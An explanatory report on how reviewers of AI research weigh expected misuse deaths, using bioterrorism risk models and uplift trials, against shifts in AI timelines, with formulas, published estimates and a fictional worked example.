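# Weighing expected misuse deaths against shifts in AI timelines when judging a research result

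## Two kinds of harm a published AI result can do

Publishing an AI research result can do harm in two ways. The result may help someone who wants to hurt people, such as a fraudster, a terrorist group or a hostile state. It may also speed up AI development, so that very powerful systems arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them. Researchers estimate harm from misuse in incidents or deaths, and harm from acceleration in days or years of lost time, multiplied by the value of that time. Some results carry both hazards, and judging them requires comparing deaths with lost time.

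In this report, a reviewer is anyone who decides whether and how a result is published, such as an author holding back a draft, a laboratory's internal panel, a funder, or a journal.

### The reviewer's choices

A reviewer can publish a result, publish part of it, delay it, share it privately or withhold it. Partial publication is possible because an AI result usually comes in pieces. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the basic insight, the detailed results, the code, the datasets, the trained network and easy-to-use tools, and point out that each piece helps different people. A capable team can rebuild the code from a good paper, so releasing the code mostly helps less capable teams. Releasing the trained network mostly helps people who could not afford to train it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers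 learned in training) anyone can download, run and alter.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) is a recent example of partial publication. The researchers studied how people can manipulate what AI search tools cite. They published their measurements, arguing that defenders need them more than manipulators, who can already buy the know-how, but withheld the templates for generating the content. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contains a more formal version of the same idea, with four levels of disclosure meant to let outsiders check a claim without receiving a dangerous capability.

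The best-known delay is that of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company held back the parameters of the larger versions because it feared a flood of fake reviews, comments and news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own copy. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that holding the model back was therefore futile. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to help people defend against such text. Researchers had to email the team for the larger version until the team released it publicly several months later.

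A privately shared result is more likely to leak with each additional recipient. The AI company Conjecture calculated in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21%. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish research aimed at making AI systems better at all kinds of tasks, because it did not want to speed up progress.

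### Information hazards

OpenAI feared what particular people would do with GPT-2, while Anthropic feared the pace of the whole field. Both concerns are about information hazards, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as risks that arise when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom says that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of the information are so much larger.

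He sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. Just the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb is an idea hazard, since a well-prepared developer can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a dangerous possibility already in the open literature, which saves an adversary the search. Clumsy attempts to hide information can also create this hazard, because an adversary who notices them learns that the information is worth finding.

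Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects, which distinguishes the two harms. A misuse hazard is the chance that a result helps someone cause deliberate harm. For example, criminals have used speech synthesis to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, so a paper on making synthetic voices more lifelike carries a misuse hazard. Bostrom's nearest category is the enemy hazard, in which an enemy obtains information and becomes a greater threat.

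An acceleration hazard is the chance that a result brings transformative AI sooner and so leaves less time to prepare. A clear example is a technique that trains neural networks faster, even if the people who use it intend no harm. Conjecture's policy covered only acceleration hazards. Its examples included leaking such a technique, but also revealing that the company was using a technique already in the literature, which is Bostrom's attention hazard applied to the pace of AI. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) starts from the same worry and examines how states could check compliance with an international halt on research likely to advance the most capable systems. One of his 28 candidate mechanisms is review before publication. He leaves open which research such a halt should forbid.

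Bostrom has no category for lost time. The closest is his "development hazard", in which progress in a field creates new capabilities that do damage whether or not any particular rival exists today. But this category also includes technologies that many people could abuse, so it covers both misuse and acceleration. His discussion of military research is more relevant, because the harm it describes comes from weapons arriving early, even if they might well have been developed eventually. A country far ahead of its rivals gains little by inventing the next generation of weapons, because the designs leak and both sides then advance faster, perhaps to a level where wars are more destructive. Such a country may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping its lead.

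Transformative AI means AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, adopted a definition of this sort in 2016. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because it sounds so much like talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The definition is also vague, so nobody can say exactly when transformative AI arrives. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that even if AI systems outperformed people in a wide range of jobs, it would be far from obvious what makes the resulting change comparable to the industrial revolution. This vagueness affects a timeline shift, meaning how much sooner transformative AI arrives because of a result, less than it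 affects the date itself, since the shift is the difference between two dates and the same vague threshold applies to both.

### Expected harm, compared with what?

Nobody knows in advance whether a result will do harm, so reviewers who want a number use expected value. They multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. For example, a 1% chance of a fire that kills 50 people equals 0.5 expected deaths. This figure is an average over many similar risks, and reviewers can use it to compare a small chance of a large loss with a large chance of a small one.

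The probability that matters is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, which is called uplift. If a burglar can open a certain safe one time in ten, and two times in ten after reading a manual, the manual's uplift is ten percentage points. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes each actor as standing on a partly built ladder. Some rungs are already there, AI adds a few more, and the rest are still missing. Only the rungs that AI adds count towards uplift.

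This is a counterfactual comparison between a world where the reviewer publishes the result and one where the reviewer does not. Other people keep working in both, so publication often changes only when the result becomes available. The counterfactual lead, L, is the time until someone else would have made the same result available.

Different people also wait different lengths of time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a laboratory that has a dangerous but useful AI model and may restrict or release it. Each group outside finds an adequate substitute at a random moment, with a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If the model's usefulness to a group is $q$, releasing it now raises that group's expected capability at a date $t$ years ahead by

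$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and defenders at a rate of 0.70, an average wait of about 1.43 years. If $t$ is one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of holding a substitute without the release, so release adds only 39% of the model's usefulness. Release adds 50% for a defender and nearly all of it for an opportunist with no other route. These rates are Commey's assumptions, not measurements. Commey also says that fast adversaries are not enough to justify release, because damage by opportunists or irreversible losses may reverse the ranking.

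### Attackers, defenders and the missing date

Commey builds on Shevlane and Dafoe, whose framework is the standard starting point for assessing misuse. They ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker gains little from a paper if he would have worked out its contents himself or learned them from other attackers. He also gains little if he cannot use it, which requires noticing the paper, understanding it, and having the money, equipment and skill to apply it. Publication therefore most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

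Defenders have to pass the same tests, and in addition somebody has to work on a fix, an effective fix has to be possible, and it has to reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete cure was to replace master-keyed systems by hand. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits social habits that no one can patch, such as recognising one another by voice. From comparing fields rather than counting attacks, they tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

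Shevlane and Dafoe exclude a consideration that many researchers would put first, which is that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway. They argue that a researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to adopt. This is reasonable because if every reviewer assumes a rival is six months behind, nobody holds anything back, and results come out as fast as if there were no reviewers. But a reviewer who withholds a result alone delays it by only six months, so L is the right quantity for predicting the effect of a single decision. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is better for a laboratory or journal writing a rule that others will copy, since the relevant delay may then be much longer than L.

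Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that their framework covers deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of science and structural risks such as military instability. They consider when to disclose a result, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but the framework doesn't account for how disclosure might change the date of transformative AI. Under it, a paper on a training technique that sped up every leading laboratory but was useless to attackers would do no harm to security, though someone worried about acceleration might think it the most harmful paper of the year.

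### Why the units differ

Misuse harm is the sum of the harm expected from each would-be attacker, which depends on their chance of trying, the uplift the result gives them and the number of victims. The total is measured in expected deaths per year for as long as the result makes a difference. Past attacks can be used to check whether the estimate for each factor is plausible. Each factor can also change independently of the others. For example, better locks at one laboratory stop one kind of attacker without affecting the rest.

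A timeline shift cannot be broken up in this way, because it moves a single date for everyone. A lost day is harmful only because of the work people would have done in it, such as safety research, legislation or building defences. The size of the harm depends on how much that work would have lowered the chance of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The risk per lost year, written r, is the number of percentage points of existential risk added for each year sooner that transformative AI arrives, before subtracting any benefit of earlier arrival. There are no earlier transitions to transformative AI to check r against. Researchers disagree about its size, and some doubt that an earlier date is bad on balance.

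Reviewers who agreed on r could still disagree about values. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. Someone who holds this view counts extinction as the deaths of everyone alive. Someone who rejects it may also count all the generations that would have followed, which makes the loss from the same probability vastly larger. The exchange rate, the number of expected misuse deaths that a reviewer treats as equal to one day of timeline shift, therefore combines a forecast with a moral judgement.

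### A fictional example: the long-task method

In this fictional example, a research team discovers the long-task method, a training method that lets AI agents finish longer technical tasks. An agent here is an AI system that works through many steps by itself, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Other groups are working on the same problem, and one of them would find and publish the method in half a year, so L is 0.5 years.

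The method creates a misuse hazard because an agent that can work on a technical task for longer can also get further in breaking into a computer network without help. It creates an acceleration hazard because AI developers can give their agents longer stretches of AI research. It is also useful for safety, because researchers can only test whether an agent still follows its instructions late in a long task if the agent gets that far.

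The team's reviewer has five options. She could publish everything, publish the measurements of how the agents behave but withhold the training recipe and code, wait three months, send the method to a few safety groups and trust them not to leak it, or withhold it entirely, which would delay its spread by six months at most. Partial publication is less safe than it looks, because knowing that such a method exists is an idea hazard and might help a rival group develop it sooner. If she publishes in full today, safety researchers, attackers and every AI developer in the world will have the method six months earlier than they otherwise would.

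## Estimating the deaths a result could add through misuse

A reviewer can estimate the deaths that publication would add by multiplying three numbers:

$$D = L \times \Delta p \times m.$$

The expected number of added deaths is $D = L \times \Delta p \times m$, where $L$ is the counterfactual lead in years, $\Delta p$ is the added yearly probability of a successful attack, and $m$ is the mean number of deaths in such an attack. Suppose a result comes out two years earlier than it otherwise would have and raises the yearly chance of a certain kind of bombing from 1% to 3%. If such a bombing kills 100 people on average, publication adds 2 × 0.02 × 100 = 4 expected deaths.

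The formula includes the lead because attackers would eventually get the result from someone else. The extra time still counts if the attack comes later. Someone who starts work in March instead of September and attacks two years afterwards has still gained six months. Where some groups would wait longer than others for the result, as in Commey's model, the attackers' wait is the one that matters for misuse.

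Nobody can observe $\Delta p$ directly, so analysts break it into parts that they can at least argue about:

$$\Delta p \approx N \times t \times u.$$

Here $N$ is the number of people capable of using the result, $t$ is the chance that each tries in a given year, and $u$ is the uplift. If 10,000 people could use a result, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying, and the uplift is five percentage points, then $\Delta p$ is 0.05 percentage points. The approximation works as long as attacks are rare and the result changes only the chance of success. But a useful result may also raise $N$ by enabling people who could not have attempted the attack before, or raise $t$ by tempting people who would have thought it hopeless.

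### Harms that rarely kill

Fraud and most cyberattacks kill nobody, so a reviewer who counts only deaths would score them at zero. She can use the same multiplication with $m$ as a sum of money, or leave out $m$ and count incidents. Because these attacks are common, she needs the expected number of successful attacks a year instead of a probability.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates expected economic damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It separates three ways AI can raise the total: attackers may succeed more often, make more attempts, or go after larger and better defended victims. If a gang makes 100 attempts a year, succeeds in ten and takes $1,000 each time, the total is $10,000. Doubling the success rate, the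 number of attempts or the amount taken each time raises the total to $20,000, and doubling all three raises it to $80,000.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the inputs. Analysts first estimate them for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then choose observable signs of a model's abilities, such as a test score, and ask experts how much a given score would change each factor. The experts answer in ranges. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges and multiplies them to produce a spread of possible totals.

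AI can lower the average success rate of attacks while increasing the number of victims. If skilled intruders make 100 attempts and succeed in 30, and AI draws in beginners who make 200 more and succeed in four, the average success rate falls from 30% to about 11%. For this reason *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares AI-enabled cyber harm with a statutory benchmark of $1 billion, applies a separate success rate to the added attempts. It estimates those attempts as a fraction of existing attacks, and it notes that this is a weakness because the number of attacks may come to depend on AI capabilities rather than the number of attackers. A result that improves autonomous agents makes that shift more likely.

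### From a capability test to a number of deaths

Estimates of deaths from misuse usually focus on biological attacks, because an epidemic can kill millions. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) analyses one narrow threat, an individual or very small group that makes a virus and starts an epidemic. He wrote the report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. AI companies test whether their models can help with biology, and Righetti wanted to know what a worrying result would mean for the number of people killed.

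Righetti's model multiplies six factors. The first is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. The next three are the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police, and the chance that such a person tries in a given year. The last two are the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, which he defines as at least 10,000 deaths, and the average number of deaths if it does.

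He compares today's risk with a hypothetical future in which AI passes two tests. In a randomized trial, it enables an extra 10 percentage points of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps such people write attack plans that a panel of security specialists judges satisfactory. The scenario assumes that nobody has added new safeguards. These are the inputs that change:

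| Group | People | Able to succeed in a laboratory | Yearly chance of trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% | 0.3 per million, unchanged |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.03 per million, rising to 0.06 |
| Everyone else with the means | 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 0.01 per million, rising to 0.02 |

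Righetti holds the other factors fixed. He assumes that about 67% of the PhDs and 26% of the other two groups get past the practical obstacles. His table labels these percentages as the shares who are stopped, but his totals can only be reproduced if they are the shares who get through. He also assumes that a release becomes an epidemic 20% of the time and then kills 2.5 million people on average.

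For the PhDs, the baseline calculation is 150,000 × 20% × 67%, or about 20,000 capable people. At 0.3 per million, the chance that one of them attacks in a given year is 0.6%, and a fifth of that is 0.12%. The graduates add about 0.03% and everyone else 0.01%, for a total of 0.16%. Righetti's simulation gives 0.15%. With the AI inputs, the same arithmetic gives 1.1%. His figure is 1.05%, which he rounds to 1.0%.

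The group that accounts for most of the risk also changes. The PhDs account for about three quarters of it at the baseline, but the graduates account for about 60% in the AI scenario because there are so many of them. This explains why Righetti concentrates on novices and why he thinks a small amount of help would not do much. From past plots and other evidence, he estimates that of the people who try for a month, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. An AI system would therefore have to help people who are likely to give up early.

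More people also have to be willing to try. Righetti finds that expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their chance of trying rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. In his main scenario he doubles the chance of trying, which no laboratory test can measure, because he reasons that people are more likely to try if they know AI has improved their odds.

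Expected deaths in the scenario rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the added 12,000 at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life. Dividing 12,000 by the 0.85 percentage point rise in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. This is lower than the 2.5 million he entered because 2,000 and 14,000 are the medians of his simulation results, not the averages.

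GovAI's full report and its web summary, both titled *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, give different numbers. The summary gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths a year. The calculations below use the full report's figures, which are a rise from 0.15% to 1.0% and 12,000 added deaths.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. With the AI capability, their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% and their median deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. For the six experts alone, deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000. The same capability therefore adds 12,000 deaths a year by Righetti's estimate, 6,000 by the whole group's and 2,000 by the experts', even though they had all read the same argument. Righetti calls the medians similar, which is fair given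 how wide the ranges are. His own 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year.

### What a larger group of forecasters expected

Righetti's reviewers had seen his numbers, which may have pulled their answers towards his. A larger survey avoids that problem. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

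The rise of 1.2 percentage points implies at least 1,200 added deaths a year, since every epidemic in the question kills more than 100,000 people. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths, the same rise would mean 30,000. But 1,200 may not be the minimum for misuse alone, because "human-caused" can also cover accidents.

The experts also thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' parameters private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and if the law made sellers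 of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The floor on added deaths then drops from 950 a year to 100.

This matters for publication because a reviewer's decision may determine whether one of those safeguards exists. An open-weight model's parameters can't be kept private, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for such models is far higher, at 100,000 deaths a year. The effect of publishing a training method is less direct, since the method may be used in well-protected commercial models, open-weight ones, or both, and DNA screening works in all of these cases.

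The median respondent expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before the study came out. Taken literally, the experts' answers put the risk at 1.5% already. But people who think an ability is many years away may imagine that an AI with that ability would also be good at many other things. An AI that passes the test early may lack those other abilities, so the 1.5% may be too high. To find out, researchers would need to watch people use AI in a laboratory.

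### Uplift in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone over eight weeks on tasks that together model making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The main measure was how many participants finished the three core tasks.

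Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, so AI showed no uplift on the headline measure.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers therefore pooled the results of all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The AI group also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

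Righetti's scenario needs a much larger effect than 2.62 times, because he assumes that graduates' success rate rises elevenfold, from 1% to 11%. The comparison is closer in percentage points. The range for the three core tasks also ends at 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about 17%, a gain of nearly 11 points. So the trial can't quite rule out a 10-point gain, though it gives no reason to expect one. Success was also easier in the trial than in the complete project Righetti has in mind, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

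The trial also provides a check on forecasts. Hong and colleagues report a companion survey in which experts and superforecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, respondents underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test. An estimate that corrects for only one of these errors will be skewed.

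AI greatly improves novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of these tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were getting less out of them than they could have.

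One explanation for the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the laboratory trial, said in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced answers that looked plausible but were wrong. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because better models would fix bad advice but might do much less for people who lack hands-on skill.

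Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one of the tasks, about half of the AI users who got as far as asking for materials had already made wrong choices at a stage that requires only a computer. The original analysis had counted nearly all of them as past that stage. Among only the people who made the right choices, the success rate in the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so the 1.42 estimate applies to a generation of models that is already old. This doesn't prove that a repeat of the trial would show a large uplift, because some of the misled participants would have failed anyway. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case.

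### Thin evidence and heavy tails

There is very little evidence behind these numbers. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, and Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological attacks worldwide between 1970 and 2019. He rates the evidence as low for three of his six factors: how many people could succeed in a laboratory, how many would try, and how often a release would spread. Survey respondents split into two camps on the last factor, over whether a design that could cause an epidemic exists, so the average of their answers reflects a view that few of them hold.

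The three sources also share an author, Righetti, who co-wrote the forecasting study, used its survey in his own report, and is a senior author on the laboratory trial. This suggests he knows the subject, but it also means that the sources don't independently confirm each other. He also points out that experts on nuclear terrorism have used similar models and reached very different answers.

People often argue that misuse harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous events make up much of the average. Suppose nine attacks kill ten people each and one kills a million. The typical attack kills ten people, but the average is about 100,000. Someone with accurate records of only the nine smaller attacks would estimate the average at ten.

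For the same reason, we can learn little from the absence of epidemics since 1970. If the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, there is a 93% chance of seeing none in 50 years. At 1.0% a year, the chance is still about 60%. Because a record with no epidemics is likely at either rate, it cannot show that the risk is negligible or that Righetti's figure is right.

The tail also affects which number a reviewer should take from a simulation. An expected value is a mean, but Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths is a median, with a 5% chance that the true figure is above 305,000. If his uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative but may be very large, the mean is about 80,000. That figure depends on the assumed curve, and most of the gap between the mean and the median comes from the extreme cases, which people know least about.

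For this reason the heavy-tail reply is only partly convincing. A small chance of a disaster can outweigh everything that has happened so far, but this reasoning also lets anyone raise an estimate by imagining a worse disaster. Righetti's treatment of epidemic size shows how much the largest events affect the estimate. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Without events that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Natural epidemics have occasionally been that deadly, but the forecasters, and especially the experts, thought a human-caused one was far less likely to kill that many. A reviewer can at least calculate the total with and without the largest events to show how much they contribute.

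### The long-task method: 350 expected deaths

The most direct misuse of the long-task method is in breaking into computer networks, and the reviewer can estimate that damage in money. But an agent that can stay with a long project might also help a novice get further towards a biological weapon. In the example, access to the method raises the yearly probability of a lone-actor epidemic from 0.15%, Righetti's baseline, to 0.20%. With a lead of half a year and 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, the figure implied by his results, full publication adds

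$$0.5 \times 0.0005 \times 1{,}400{,}000 = 350$$

expected deaths. Almost certainly the true number will be zero. The 350 stands for a one in 4,000 chance of an epidemic that would not otherwise have happened. If the reviewer waits three months before publishing, the remaining lead is a quarter of a year and the figure falls to 175.

The increase of 0.05 percentage points is an invented number, and the evidence on uplift suggests it is fairly pessimistic for a single training method, though not absurd. In Righetti's model, people without a biology PhD contribute about 0.04 percentage points of the baseline risk. If the method multiplied their success by 1.42, as mid-2025 AI may have done in the laboratory, the risk would rise by less than 0.02 points. Their success would have to rise about 2.2-fold to add the full 0.05 points, unless the method also helped trained biologists or led more people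 to try.

Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the rest:

| Assumption | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| The example as it stands | 350 |
| An epidemic kills 2.5 million, Righetti's own average | 625 |
| An epidemic kills 100,000, the threshold in the forecasting study | 25 |
| Novices' success rises 1.42-fold and nothing else changes | about 120 |
| Other groups need two years to find the method | 1,400 |

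The reviewer knows the last of these best, because she can ask colleagues how close rival groups are. No one can tell her how many people an epidemic would kill. The estimate of 350 deaths also accounts only for what attackers gain. Vaccine developers and public health agencies would get the method half a year early too, and any deaths they prevented would have to be subtracted from the total.

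## Estimating how far a result moves AI timelines

Nobody can observe a timeline shift, even afterwards, because nobody can see when transformative AI would have arrived without the result. A reviewer has to calculate the shift from estimates she can make today. She can estimate how much the result speeds up the whole field and for how long, or estimate how much computing it saves and convert that into time.

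### Multiplying a speed-up by the lead

The simpler calculation is

$$\text{timeline shift} = s \times L,$$

where $s$ is the fraction by which the result speeds up the whole field and $L$ is the counterfactual lead. Suppose a result makes the field 1% faster, and someone else would have published it two years later. In those two years the field does 2.02 years' worth of work at its old pace, so it gains 0.02 years, or about a week. After that the field would have had the result anyway, so the gain stops growing. (Strictly, the field covers the gained ground at its new pace, so the shift is $sL/(1+s)$, but for small speed-ups the difference doesn't matter.)

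The hard part to estimate is $s$, because it refers to the whole field. If a tool makes a tenth of all AI research work 10% faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the field moves only about 1% faster. Even 1% may be too high, because researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

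For acceleration, $L$ is the wait of the developers most likely to build transformative AI, rather than the attackers' wait used for misuse. If the leading company already uses a technique in secret, publishing it helps only that company's rivals and may barely change the date of transformative AI.

### Converting a computing saving into time

Many AI papers report that a new technique trains an equally good model with less computing. A reviewer can turn such a saving into time by asking how long the field normally takes to make a gain of that size. If efficiency grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the answer in years is

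$$\frac{\ln(1 + c)}{\ln g},$$

where $c$ is the saving and ln is the natural logarithm. A saving of 10% here means that the old technique needs 10% more computing than the new one. The logarithms are there because efficiency multiplies from year to year. If it triples every year, then after $t$ years it has grown by a factor of $3^t$, and the formula finds the $t$ for which $3^t = 1.1$. That is 0.087 years, or about 32 days. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the same saving is worth 19 days.

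Estimates of $g$ differ a lot. Cunningham and colleagues use 3, which Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looks for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one with less computing. It reports yearly gains from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, and describes the method as quite unreliable. The lowest figures come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which found that progress depends on the size of the training run.

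| Yearly growth in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Time value of a 10% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 86 days |
| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, the largest runs | 38 days |
| 3× | The value Cunningham and colleagues use | 32 days |
| 6× | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 19 days |
| 10× | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 15 days |

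The work by Gundlach and colleagues also suggests that $c$ is hard to estimate from small experiments. Together, the innovations they tested made small-scale training only about eight times as efficient, while an earlier estimate put the whole field's gain over a decade at 22,000 times. Most of the gains appear only in large training runs. An academic team that measures a 10% saving on a small model therefore doesn't know whether a leading company would save 2%, 10% or 30%.

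They also found that a few big changes account for most of the progress. At the scale of 2023 models, 72% of the gain, measured logarithmically, came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. A figure such as "3× a year" averages over a few large gains and long periods of little progress, so a field that misses one small saving may wait much more or much less than 32 days for another.

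Using efficiency growth alone overstates how far a result moves timelines, because AI also improves as developers buy more chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computing for the largest training runs grows about 5× a year. If a model's ability depends on computing multiplied by efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and efficiency triples each year, the product of the two grows 15× a year. A 10% saving then moves timelines forward by only 13 days.

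### When the result is part of the trend

All these figures overstate the timeline shift if the result is one of the discoveries that make up the trend. When efficiency triples in a year, the field has made the equivalent of eleven or twelve separate 10% gains. Suppose one of them is published in January instead of July, when another group would have published the same technique, and the others come out on their usual dates. From January to July, developers are 10% more efficient than they would have been. From July on, their efficiency is the same as it would have been anyway.

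So the 32 days are a temporary head start. They would shift timelines permanently only if the saving added to everything else the field was going to discover, and nobody else ever found it. If transformative AI arrives years later, the only lasting gain comes from what developers did with the extra efficiency while they had it, such as running experiments sooner or building on the technique. Multiplying the research speed-up by the length of the lead gives the size of that gain. If the extra efficiency made research 5% faster for those six months, the field would keep a gain of about 9 days.

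The conversion is still useful as a check. A reviewer who estimates a three-month shift from a result that saves 10% of computing has almost certainly made a mistake, unless the result has some other effect.

### Christiano's estimate for human feedback

Very few people have publicly estimated how far their own work moved AI timelines. Christiano did so in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they rate highly. He worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 to make AI safer, but it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell, and some safety researchers thought he had done more harm than good.

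Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called both numbers wild guesses. They are consistent with each other, since over four years a speed-up of 0.2% comes to 3 days and a speed-up of 0.5% to 7 days. (The length of the period replaces $L$ here, because he was estimating the effect of years of work instead of one result.) But this doesn't show that either guess is accurate, and he may well have derived one from the other.

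His main reason for a low estimate was that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so they should account for a small part of its progress. He also thought RLHF mattered little commercially at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Finally, he expected slower progress later to offset part of any speed-up, which bears more on how much a shift matters than on how large it is.

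### The argument over ChatGPT

OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months before Christiano's post, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, did not see how anyone could still call RLHF commercially unimportant. He argued in the comments that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, that its effect was like adding about $10 billion of investment in AI, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF.

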